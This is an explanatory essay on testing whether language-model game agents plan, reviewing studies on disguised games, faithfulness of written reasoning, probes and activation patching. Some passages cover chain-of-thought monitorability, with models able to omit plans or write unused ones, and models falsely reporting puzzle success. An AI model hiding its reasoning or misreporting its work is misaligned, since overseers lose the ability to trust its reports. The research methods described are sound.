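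Six language models chose moves on 40 of the boards in two versions. One version stated that there had been no earlier conflict, and the other that an opponent had captured one of the model's pieces. Qwen-Plus changed its move on 33 per cent of the boards and DeepSeek-Chat on 20 per cent. The other four models changed theirs on 6 per cent or fewer. With only 40 boards, the true rate for Qwen-Plus could plausibly be from about 20 to 48 per cent.

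Qwen-Plus made a retaliatory capture on 80 per cent of boards after hearing about the earlier capture and on 68 per cent without hearing about it, so not all of these captures were revenge. A past capture could also be a clue to how an opponent plays, so it can be reasonable to take it into account. In a bomb-placing game, the tester should include a control version with an irrelevant sentence about the rival, and count only the additional changes that the relevant sentence produces.

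Jain and Kumar also compared the models with three baseline players. One moved at random. Another, a heuristic player, scored each move by its immediate result, with a large bonus for captures. The third, a search program, looked two moves ahead, averaging over the dice and assuming opponents would reply well. It beat the heuristic player in 59 per cent of 200 games.

All six models chose the same move as the search program only 40 to 46 per cent of the time. Overall agreement is again hard to interpret, so the diagnostic positions, where the heuristic player and the search program choose different moves, are more useful. When a player could either capture a piece or bring one of its own home for good, the heuristic player always captured and the search program always brought its piece home. DeepSeek-Chat and Gemma 3 12B always captured. Claude 3.5 Haiku brought its piece home 88 per cent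 of the time, which might look like lookahead.

But Haiku preferred to move towards home even when it was the wrong choice. When the only alternative to capturing was to enter or advance along the final stretch, the search program captured 98 per cent of the time and Haiku 20 per cent. Haiku's apparent foresight was probably a simple preference for getting home, which passed one test for the same reason that the dead-end rule passes the exit test but failed in a different kind of position. All six models were small or older, so the results are more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to what current models can do.

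### The same game in disguise

If a model makes a different move when the board is rotated, or when bombs are called seeds, it is responding to something other than the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes such changes to a grid world without changing the task's difficulty, and combines them with measurements inside the model.

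Rada and Lisý (2026) went further in August by disguising whole games, in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. They rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe so that the game looked different but the moves and their consequences stayed the same. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Claiming a number is the same as marking a cell, because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total is 30. In another version, players try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

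Nine models played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows how often six of them chose a best move, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. It also shows how often summaries of the models' reasoning identified the game as tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, sum of 30 | Named the game, sum of 30 | Best moves, river | Named the game, river |
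|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% | 42.4% | 84.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 25.6% | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% | 58.1% | 95.3% | 85.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% | 63.3% | 72.1% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 99.5% | 43.5% | 99.1% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% | 97.8% |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the models were mostly working out their moves, not just recalling familiar positions. The best evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite played almost perfectly in the version with a sum of 30 but named the game in only a quarter of its summaries. But a model may recognise a game without naming it. In the river version, Flash Lite and Qwen made the fewest best moves of all nine models and also named the game least often, so recognition may have helped the others.

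The disguises also made the models write more. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and about 3,600 in the river version. In a real-time game, a disguise could make a model play worse just by slowing it down, so the tester should pause the game while the model replies.

The results for Nim were similar. Players take turns removing stones from piles, and in this version, whoever takes the last stone loses. Rada and Lisý disguised the piles as light bulbs to dim or as people escaping across a grid. They also reversed the game, so that players added stones until the piles reached a target. GPT-5.4 named Nim in 75.7 per cent of its summaries for the reversed game, but still made a best move every time.

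A model can play a disguised game well without looking far ahead. In tic-tac-toe, a player can do fairly well by completing a line if possible and otherwise blocking the opponent's. Connect Four demands more lookahead, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games to a tree-search program of moderate strength, making only about ten moves per game. Stronger models have appeared since, but the contrast suggests that an agent tested only in one small corner of a board may not plan equally well on the rest.

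The story told about a game can change how a model plays even if the rules stay the same. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, wrote three detective games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. All three had the same stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around. Across 1,890 sessions with three models, the models talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these three actions as the personality the researchers had assigned to the model.

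Adapting to what each game required does not fully explain why the models played differently across games. In the medical story, two of the three models were less likely to succeed in sessions where they talked more, and the same was true of testing in the crime story. But more reading was associated with success in the computer story, and the games had slightly different numbers of documents and characters, so some of the difference in play may have been sensible.

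A bomb-placing game described as a war might therefore produce more attacks than the same game described as a children's party. The tester should keep the wording fixed within each pair of boards, then repeat the full set under several descriptions. If the agent bombs more often under the war description but the 36-point difference between sealed and open boards remains, the description has made it more aggressive without changing how it takes the exit into account.

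### Strange boards and misread ones

Altered boards may be unlike anything that comes up in play. In the corridor above, for example, an agent would have to collect seven power-ups to get an eight-cell blast. An agent that plans well in ordinary games might fail there because the position is unfamiliar.

Rada and Lisý found a possible case of this. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the smaller models, did worse at ordinary tic-tac-toe against a tree-search program that sometimes made mistakes than against a perfect player. It drew 68 of 100 games against the weaker opponent and 80 against the stronger. Most of the difference came from illegal or unreadable moves, which ended 23 games against the weaker opponent and 8 against the stronger. They suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that were rare in the model's training data.

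The tester can reduce this problem by starting from recorded games and making small changes that could have happened in play, such as putting back a wooden wall that a bomb destroyed a few steps earlier. The tester can also include equally strange boards on which the right move is obvious. If the agent handles those, strangeness alone does not explain its failures on the others. Some strange boards are still needed, because familiar ones are the easiest to play from memory.

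An agent may also fail because it has misread the board. If it thinks x is a wall, it will bomb B on the open board even if it plans perfectly. Illegal moves are one warning sign. In LudoBench, Jain and Kumar described the rules but did not list the legal moves, and Qwen-2.5-7B chose an illegal move about 40 per cent of the time. We can learn little about strategy from the choices of a model that so often gets the rules or the board wrong.

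Researchers who study rats face a similar problem. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food after researchers have tried to put it off the food, it may be pressing out of habit, or it may never have acquired the aversion. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that pressed as much as before but went less often to the place where the food was delivered. They had therefore acquired the aversion, but their pressing did not reflect it.

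For a language model, the equivalent is the reading check from the third section. The tester asks which cells B could reach before the bomb explodes, and whether B would be safe there. This is done in a separate conversation because asking before the move in the same one might prompt the model to plan when it otherwise would not. The tester can then look only at boards where the model answers correctly. If the model still bombs as often when x is open as when x is sealed, misreading is no longer a good explanation, and the model can find the exit when asked but does not use it to choose its move.

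## Do the reasons the model writes explain its moves?

A model that can find an exit when a tester asks may also mention exits unprompted in the text it writes around its moves. To judge how much this text explains about the model's choice, we first need to know when the model wrote it.

Each token in a language model's reply depends on the text before it, so reasoning written before a move, often called a chain of thought, can affect the move. If a model works through its opponent's exits in writing and then lays a bomb, the written reasoning may itself be the planning. A short reason returned with the move can affect the move only if the reason comes first in the reply.

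An *account given afterwards*, when someone asks the model why it moved as it did, comes too late to affect the move. The model can write one by looking at the board and the move, and may supply a purpose it didn't have when it moved. A tester can check how far to trust such accounts by showing the model a bomb that SimpleAgent laid, telling the model that the bomb was its own, and asking for the reason. If the model describes SimpleAgent's bomb as a careful trap, its accounts of its own bombs are poor evidence of planning.

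When a model gives a short reason for its move, it matters which of the two it writes first. TokenBrawl's models reply in JSON, with a move and a "reasoning" field. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) considered a similar format for a game in which one model sees a bomb and another has the instructions for defusing it. Models often wrote the action first and justified it afterwards, because a JSON format cannot fix the order of its fields. The log of a bomb-placing game should therefore keep each reply exactly as the model wrote it, including the order of the fields.

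A reason written too late to affect its own move can still affect the next one. In ARC Prize's *SnakeBench*, where language models play Snake against each other, each prompt includes the model's reason for its last move. A model that wrote "going round to cut off its exit" would see those words one step later and might continue the plan. A tester can check whether the text keeps the plan going by deleting it between moves.

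### One reason, two policies

If a model in TokenBrawl gives the reason "Moving toward brick cluster", it may be following the rule "walk to the nearest bricks". Or it may have compared two clusters, found that its rival could trap it at one of them, and chosen the other. The reason fits both policies because it gives only a destination and omits the alternatives and consequences that a planner compares.

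A reason that sounds strategic may still not explain the move. A model that bombs any opponent next to it could write "trapping the enemy" every time, because people often describe such bombs that way.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes *faithfulness*, whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, from *consistency*, whether it matches the final output. Consistency is easier to check, but a consistent reason may still be unfaithful. For example, "Moving toward brick cluster" is consistent if the character then walks to the bricks, whichever policy produced the move.

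### Checking the reason against the board

In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) had 17 language models play eight games against each other. Before each move, a model had to answer two or three questions about the position, and a program checked the answers. The game closest to bomb-placing was Surround, in which each player steers a growing line and tries to make the other crash. The models had to list what was in the neighbouring cells, name the possible moves, and judge whether these led to a safe path of at least ten empty cells. In Pong, the questions included where the ball would go.

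The table shows results for five of the models, all now old. Answer scores range from 0 to 1, and match results range from −1 (lost every match) to 1 (won every match).

| Model | Surround, answers | Surround, matches | Pong, answers | Pong, matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
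| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | −0.34 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Models that described the board correctly usually played better. Across the 17 models, the correlation between the accuracy of their answers and their match results in Surround is about 0.9. But stronger models may be better at both tasks, so the correlation does not show that the answers determined the moves. GPT-4o did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Surround, although it gave far fewer correct answers. Either its mistakes were mostly harmless or its moves did not depend much on what it had written.

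In Pong, Claude's answers were almost perfect, but it won only slightly more than it lost. Lin and colleagues watched the recordings and found that Claude always tried to centre its paddle on the ball, although the instructions told it to use the paddle's corner. The game skipped frames, so exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle wobbled around the right spot and missed. Checking Claude's statements about the ball would not have revealed this.

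The escape-set calculation can be used to check a model's claims about escape routes. If a model writes that its opponent has no way out when an exit is open two steps away, it has misread the board or miscalculated, but it may still have been trying to set a trap.

*Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) includes an example that we can check by hand. Llama 3 8B, a small model, is playing o in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the lowest free cell of a column and four in a row wins. Columns are numbered from 0.

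```
     0  1  2  3  4  5  6
6    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
4    .  .  x  .  .  .  .
3    .  o  x  .  .  .  .
2    o  x  o  .  .  .  .
1    x  o  x  .  .  .  .
```

The model's stated reason does not match its move, whether columns are counted from 0 or from 1. It wrote that it needed to block its opponent, who had two pieces in column 2 and could soon have three in a vertical row, and then it played column 3. Counting from 0, the opponent does have two stacked pieces in column 2, but a piece in column 3 does not block them. If the model was counting from 1, its move did block them, but its reason named the wrong column.

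With the numbering shown, the move also gives o three pieces on a diagonal, which the model did not mention. A fourth at column 0, row 4 would win. A reader might think the model planned this threat if they saw only the move, or that it made a block if they read only its reason.

Cipolina-Kun and colleagues also sort reasons into types, such as blocking and opponent modelling, and compare how often models use each. These counts measure how a model talks about its moves, so a reason like the one above would probably count as blocking even if the move blocked nothing.

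The harness can cause false claims too. In early experiments for GPTNT, it answered every action with "Final response processed." Models took this to mean the action had worked. After a mistake, they often reported a green light that was not there, decided they had solved the puzzle, and congratulated each other while the timer ran down.

### Checking the reason against the moves

A stated plan should help us predict what the model does next. To test this, two groups of judges can guess where the player will be three moves later, one seeing only the board and the other also reading the model's reason. If the second group guesses no better, we learn little about the moves from the reason.

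A reason such as "Moving toward brick cluster" can help the judges without involving lookahead. A conditional plan is more informative. Suppose a model writes that it will wait by a corridor until its rival goes in for a power-up, then seal the exit. It should lay the bomb if the rival goes in, but not otherwise. A sensible planner may drop a plan when the board changes, so the judges should not count that as a failure.

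Models often fail to carry out what they write. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct solution, or even a correct algorithm, but cannot execute it. In *VideoGameBench* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it should go down to a door and leave the room. It kept pressing "down" without lining its character up with the door, although it had noted earlier that the door was to the bottom left.

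*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a case closer to trapping an opponent. An agent had to build walls around a cat, and it wrote in its notes that good walls should shrink the cat's "live escape tree" instead of just filling cells near it. This is almost the idea of an escape set, but the agent did not turn it into a way of choosing walls. If a model in a bomb-placing game wrote the same thing, we would know that it had the concept of a trap, but not whether it used that concept to place bombs.

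In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The researchers tell it to calculate a score for each option, which combines the average reward so far with a bonus for options it has seldom tried, and then to pick the option with the highest score. They check the calculation and the choice separately to measure whether the model knows what to do and whether it does it.

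*PaperGuide* (2026) reports such a test with three options and two small models. Qwen 2.5 7B reasoned correctly in 13.7 per cent of steps, and in those steps it picked the best option only 41.6 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random picks. PaperGuide-7B reasoned correctly in 16.5 per cent of steps and picked the best option in 50.3 per cent of those. Larger models may do much better, but the method would work for them too.

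Statements about time need the same check. A model in a bomb-placing game might write "I must hurry" before every move just because the prompt contains a countdown. In GPTNT, none of the five models defused a bomb in the ten main missions when the clock kept running, and four ran out of time in at least half of these missions. Parekh and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to act efficiently within the time limit, but leave for future work the question of how well models judge the remaining time and adapt to it.

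*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports a test of this in timed negotiations. Agents closed more deals when the harness kept reminding them that time was short, without giving figures, than when it gave them a countdown. They seem to have struggled to adjust their strategy to the time remaining.

### Changing what the model has written

A tester can check whether written reasoning causes a move by changing the text while keeping the board the same. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid described in text.

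In one experiment, researchers gave the model the board from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then made it answer immediately. On average, the model assigned a probability of 60 to 67 per cent to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 13 to 17 per cent to the move it had originally made on that board.

In another experiment, the researchers added one sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its original choice a probability below 70 per cent, it always switched to the second. When the probability was at least 95 per cent, it still switched 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

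The text can clearly change the move, but a model that follows a sentence naming the right answer may not use its own reasoning in the same way. Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model at many points in its unaltered reasoning and made it choose a move. Typically, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where they could identify a commitment in the text, the model's preference settled before that commitment appeared in all but about one case, with a median lead of 523 tokens. Much of the later text therefore did not change which move the model preferred, although it may have made the model more confident.

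In a bomb-placing game, the tester should edit a single factual claim in the model's written reasons. In the corridor from the last section, for example, B can escape through x. If the model has written that x is open, the tester changes this to say that x is a wall and removes any later conclusions that depend on it. If the model then lays the bomb more often, and a similar edit about an irrelevant cell has no such effect, the claim about x probably helped determine the move.

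The tester can also remove the reasoning. In the invented example from the last section, the agent laid bombs in 60 per cent of sealed positions and 24 per cent of open ones. If this difference disappears when the model has to answer at once, the model probably needed the written reasoning to take the exit into account. If the difference remains, the model can take the exit into account without writing its reasoning out.

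Requiring reasons may change how a model plays. GAMEBoT's prompts made models work through questions about the board before moving. In 20 games of Connect Four, GPT-4o with these prompts won 15 and lost 5 against a copy that had to give only its move. The prompts also contained expert advice, which may explain part of the gain. Still, a model that must list its opponent's exits before every move in a bomb-placing game may plan more than it otherwise would.

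### Changing the decisive fact

The sealed and open boards from the last section can test the reason as well as the move. When the tester opens x, either, both or neither may change:

| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Move and reason | The model takes the exit into account and mentions it |
| Move only | The exit affects the move, but the reason leaves it out |
| Reason only | The model notices the exit but does not act on it |
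| Neither | The model overlooks the exit or ignores it |

The tester again needs many runs of each board, and changes in wording do not count unless they concern the exit.

Okcu and colleagues found three clear cases in which the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. They also tracked 682 changes in the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The model's answers to questions about the current board switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these, so few of the changes came from correcting a mistake about the board.

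Even when the move and the reason change together, the model may not be planning. A model that follows the rule "bomb anyone in a dead end" could bomb B and write "B is in a dead end" when x is sealed, then leave B alone when x is open. Its reason would be faithful even though its policy is reactive.

### Planning without writing it down

A model may also be planning even if it writes no plan. Before it replies with the single word "bomb", it does a great deal of computation, some of which may compare consequences.

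In November, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this ability in general. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models reason better without writing anything down when the base model, before further training, predicts text better, and that some architecture changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence that this ability is linked to text prediction. As models improve, a lack of written reasoning will therefore probably become even weaker evidence that a move was a reflex.

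Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Such a model might leave out a plan it had, or write an elaborate one it did not use.

To look for planning that the model doesn't write down, the tester can repeat the last section's tests but let the model return only a move. The hardest test combined a distant exit with an old bomb that shortened the fuse. If a model answering this way bombs B only when B cannot reach an exit in time, and does so on many unfamiliar boards, it must be comparing distance and time inside the network.

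## Can planning be found inside the network?

A neural network turns a board into a move by computing a large set of numbers, its *activations*, in a series of stages called layers. If a model compares distance and time without writing anything down, the comparison has to happen in these layers. Researchers look for it by reading information from the activations, then changing them to see whether the move changes.

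### Reading activations and changing them

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for the question "does B have a way out?", a tester shows the network thousands of boards, records its activations, and labels each record with the right answer. The probe learns from some of these records, and the tester checks it on the rest. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results for each possible answer, then pick the answer with the highest total.

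Researchers keep probes simple because the activations also contain the board in some form, and a powerful probe could compute B's exits from that itself. For the same reason, they often train a second probe on the raw board. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is no evidence that the network computes the exits.

A network may also contain information that it does not use. For example, a network that has learned to play like SimpleAgent, bombing every neighbour, might encode B's exits while mapping the walls for its own routes. A probe could then read those exits perfectly, even though the network never used them to decide when to bomb. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a simpler case, a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos takes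 no planning.

To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, the tester changes the activations but keeps the board the same. One method adds the probe's weights for an answer, such as "B can escape", to the activations, which should make the network act as if that answer were true. Another, *activation patching*, replaces some of the activations with those from a different board. If the move changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size have less effect, the information probably helped to determine the move.

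### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough use of these methods on a game-playing agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent is a neural network that learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search program. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and at each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. It solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not seen in training.

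Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would store its plan square by square. They trained probes for two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game, and if so, from which direction
- whether a box will be pushed off the square later, and if so, in which direction

Each probe predicted one of the four directions or "never". The researchers could label the squares only after each game ended, because the correct label depended on what the agent did later. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

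Most squares are "never" squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1. For a direction such as "up", it combines the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right with the share of true "up" squares it finds. Using only the 32 numbers for a single square, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the directions of the agent's steps and between 0.80 and 0.93 on those of the boxes, depending on the layer and direction. Probes given only the square's contents scored zero on three of the four directions. Adding the contents of the eight surrounding squares raised their scores to between 0.33 and 0.42.

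When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once over successive passes through the network, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the first route led a box down a short corridor, where the box would have cut the agent off from another box. A few passes later, a longer route that avoided the corridor had replaced it. In other levels, two routes ended at the same target until one switched to a free target.

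The agent also revised its plans when the researchers altered the board during play. When a new wall blocked a route, the arrows moved to another one. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in three of the five examples shown. These are selected examples on boards designed to make the plans easy to see, so we can't infer from them how often the agent revises a plan. But a measurement over 1,000 games supports them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, the routes the probes read became steadily better predictions of its later moves.

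The interventions used 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short option and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level the long way, and how often it did so when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

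| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets of random numbers, so the effect on boxes at the first layer is less certain than the others. Still, the probe weights did better in every column, and the arrows read after the intervention showed the long route, so the agent was following the plan that the probes had found.

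In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same type. They found that 59 of its 96 sets of stored numbers held planned routes. Erasing what these 59 carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the same change to the other 37. The network's weights extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. This mechanism rejects a plan because of where it leads, which makes the examples of revised plans much more convincing.

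### Sealing a corridor

One group of Sokoban levels poses a problem similar to bomb placement. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent has to push the box aside instead, much as a Pommerman player has to check that it has an escape route before laying a bomb.

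Bush and colleagues tested the agent on 200 such levels, and it failed them all. When it stood still for a few steps at the start, it solved the vast majority. In a related set of levels, it solved at least half of those with a 2-square corridor without extra time, but needed two extra steps to do so when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. We would expect this pattern from a search that works backward from the far end. The agent also solved levels it otherwise failed, without extra time, when the researchers added the weights for "the agent will step into the corridor" at the corridor's entrance. An agent that lays a fatal bomb may therefore be able to plan but have run out of computation, even if it answers within its time limit.

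Sokoban is only partly comparable to a bomb-placing game. Nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it, so a good plan stays good. A player setting a trap wants to close a corridor on someone else rather than keep corridors open, as the Sokoban agent does. The timing also differs, because a bomb matters only at the moment it explodes and a sealed corridor in Sokoban stays sealed. The Sokoban agent's plan seems to contain little about timing. Probes for "the move in three steps' time" and similar facts did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. Such a plan could include the route to an exit without showing whether B would reach it before the explosion.

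The researchers also trained an agent of the same design on a small version of Pac-Man, a game with pursuers, and found little sign that it stored its path for the rest of the game. Probes could predict which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps, though less accurately than in Sokoban, and the agent often changed large parts of its path. The researchers call these results very preliminary and report no interventions for this game.

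### A language model on a grid

A language model has no set of numbers reserved for each square of a board, so its plans may be harder to find. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports a search for plans in gpt-oss-20b, the model whose written reasoning Okcu and colleagues edited. The model received mazes as text, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and had to reach a goal by choosing one step at a time.

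The researchers first tested the model's behaviour by reflecting, rotating and transposing the mazes, and by swapping the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of mazes for each change, the model's performance did not differ significantly. When they added a locked door and a key, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent in a bomb-placing game might similarly go after a useless power-up.

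Next, they trained probes to predict what each cell of the maze contained, using activations from just before the model began to reason. A linear probe was right for only 39 per cent of cells in the 11 by 11 mazes. A small neural network was right for 76 per cent, but it can compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. The neural network placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but was poor at locating walls. After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of these maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent.

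The probes' maps showed how the model apparently represented the maze, so its moves could be compared with them. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were best on the probe's map, and about 87 per cent were best in the real maze. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were best on the probe's map. The model may therefore have been moving sensibly towards a goal that it had slightly misplaced, but many mistakes would also fit an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four directions and two of them are often equally good. A fairer comparison would use maps with the goal displaced at random by the same distance.

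Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the same probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. This is weak evidence of a plan, because paths often continue in the same direction and a probe that detected only the goal's rough location would also beat guessing.

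The interventions did not show whether the model used the map or the plan that the probes had read. The researchers recorded activations on one maze and patched them into the model's run on another, in which the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Patching a single layer changed none of 456 moves. Patching every layer at once did change the move, but only at the text of the maze or immediately before the answer. These changes don't answer the question, because patching at the maze text is close to showing the model a different maze, and patching just before the answer is close to giving it a different answer.

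### A prediction that changed nothing

To trap an opponent, an agent needs some idea of where the opponent will go. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) looked for this in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Two agents start at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid and walk up through three corridors, each towards its own goal. Neither is told the other's goal, and they are penalised if they collide in a corridor.

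Cao trained a linear probe to predict which corridor an agent's partner would take, using the agent's activations. At the start, the probe did no better than chance. At step 4 it was right 75.5 per cent of the time, and by step 5 its F1 score had reached 0.90. Cao then added the probe's weights for a different corridor to the agent's activations. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next move but did not change its behaviour over the longer run. Only the weights for the right-hand corridor had more effect than adding random numbers.

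Cao thinks the agent probably does store its partner's destination, but spreads it across many numbers in a form that the probe's weights do not match. A similar mismatch shows up in Sokoban, where Taufeeque and colleagues redirected their network in 53.2 per cent of cases by changing the numbers that stored the agent's own path, but in only 20.7 per cent by using a probe for that path.

The agent may also have made little use of its partner's destination, since it knew its own goal from the start. By step 5 the partner may already have been walking towards its corridor, in which case the probe could have been detecting the partner's position. Cao compared the probe with chance, not with a probe trained on the board, so the result does not rule this out. Cao also points out that both agents ran on the same network, so the apparent prediction about the partner may have come from their shared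 weights.

### Planning a rhyme

The best evidence that language models store information internally and use it later comes from poetry. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. They tested whether a model had already prepared the rhyme at the line break, before it began the second line.

Linear probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. The researchers then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching only the line break switched up to 63 per cent of the second lines to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Those models kept using the last word of the first line, even though the probes could detect the rhyme at the line break.

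Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Patching only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break switched 57 per cent of the lines, about nine-tenths of the full effect. The figures come from only five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, and the 95 per cent interval for the 63 per cent figure is 48 to 78, but the contrast between the models is far too large to be noise.

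Storing a rhyme does not by itself show that a model planned its line, because the first line already fixes the sound and the model could carry it forward without comparing alternatives. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require that the stored word cause the model to write it later and also shape the words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar condition. By this standard, Qwen-3 14B plans over very short distances. It writes "an" after "someone who handles financial records is" partly because it has already prepared "accountant", and it becomes less likely to write "an" when the researchers switch off the activations for "accountant". In couplets, steering the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme often changed the final word, but the words before it did not lead up to the new rhyme any better. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with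 earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which prepared the word "rabbit" and built the rest of the line to suit it.

These are small or older models, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family. Planning also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation before a model's output mainly concerns the next few tokens when the model is following an artificial grammar, but reaches further ahead when it is finding a path, which is closer to playing a bomb-placing game.

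### The same experiment with bombs

Nobody appears to have run such a test on a language model in a bomb-placing game. It could use the corridor from the altered-board tests, with A next to B, along with many other layouts:

1. For each board, compute what B's escape set would be if A laid a bomb now. Include some boards with an old bomb that shortens the fuse.
2. Pause the game, ask the model for a move and nothing else, and record its activations just before it answers.
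3. Train a linear probe to say whether each cell belongs to the set, and test it on layouts it has not seen. Train a second probe on the raw board for comparison.
4. On boards where B is trapped, change the activations towards "B can escape", and on boards where B can escape, do the reverse. Count the bombs over many runs, and repeat with random changes of the same size.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the model bombs B on 60 per cent of sealed boards and 24 per cent of open ones. If the intervention lowers the rate on sealed boards from 60 to 33 per cent, it reproduces

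(60 − 33) / (60 − 24) = 0.75

or three-quarters of the effect of really opening an exit. The tester should also try the reverse change on boards where A itself could not escape. If A now bombs there too, the change has probably made it readier to lay bombs in general and has little to do with B's exits.

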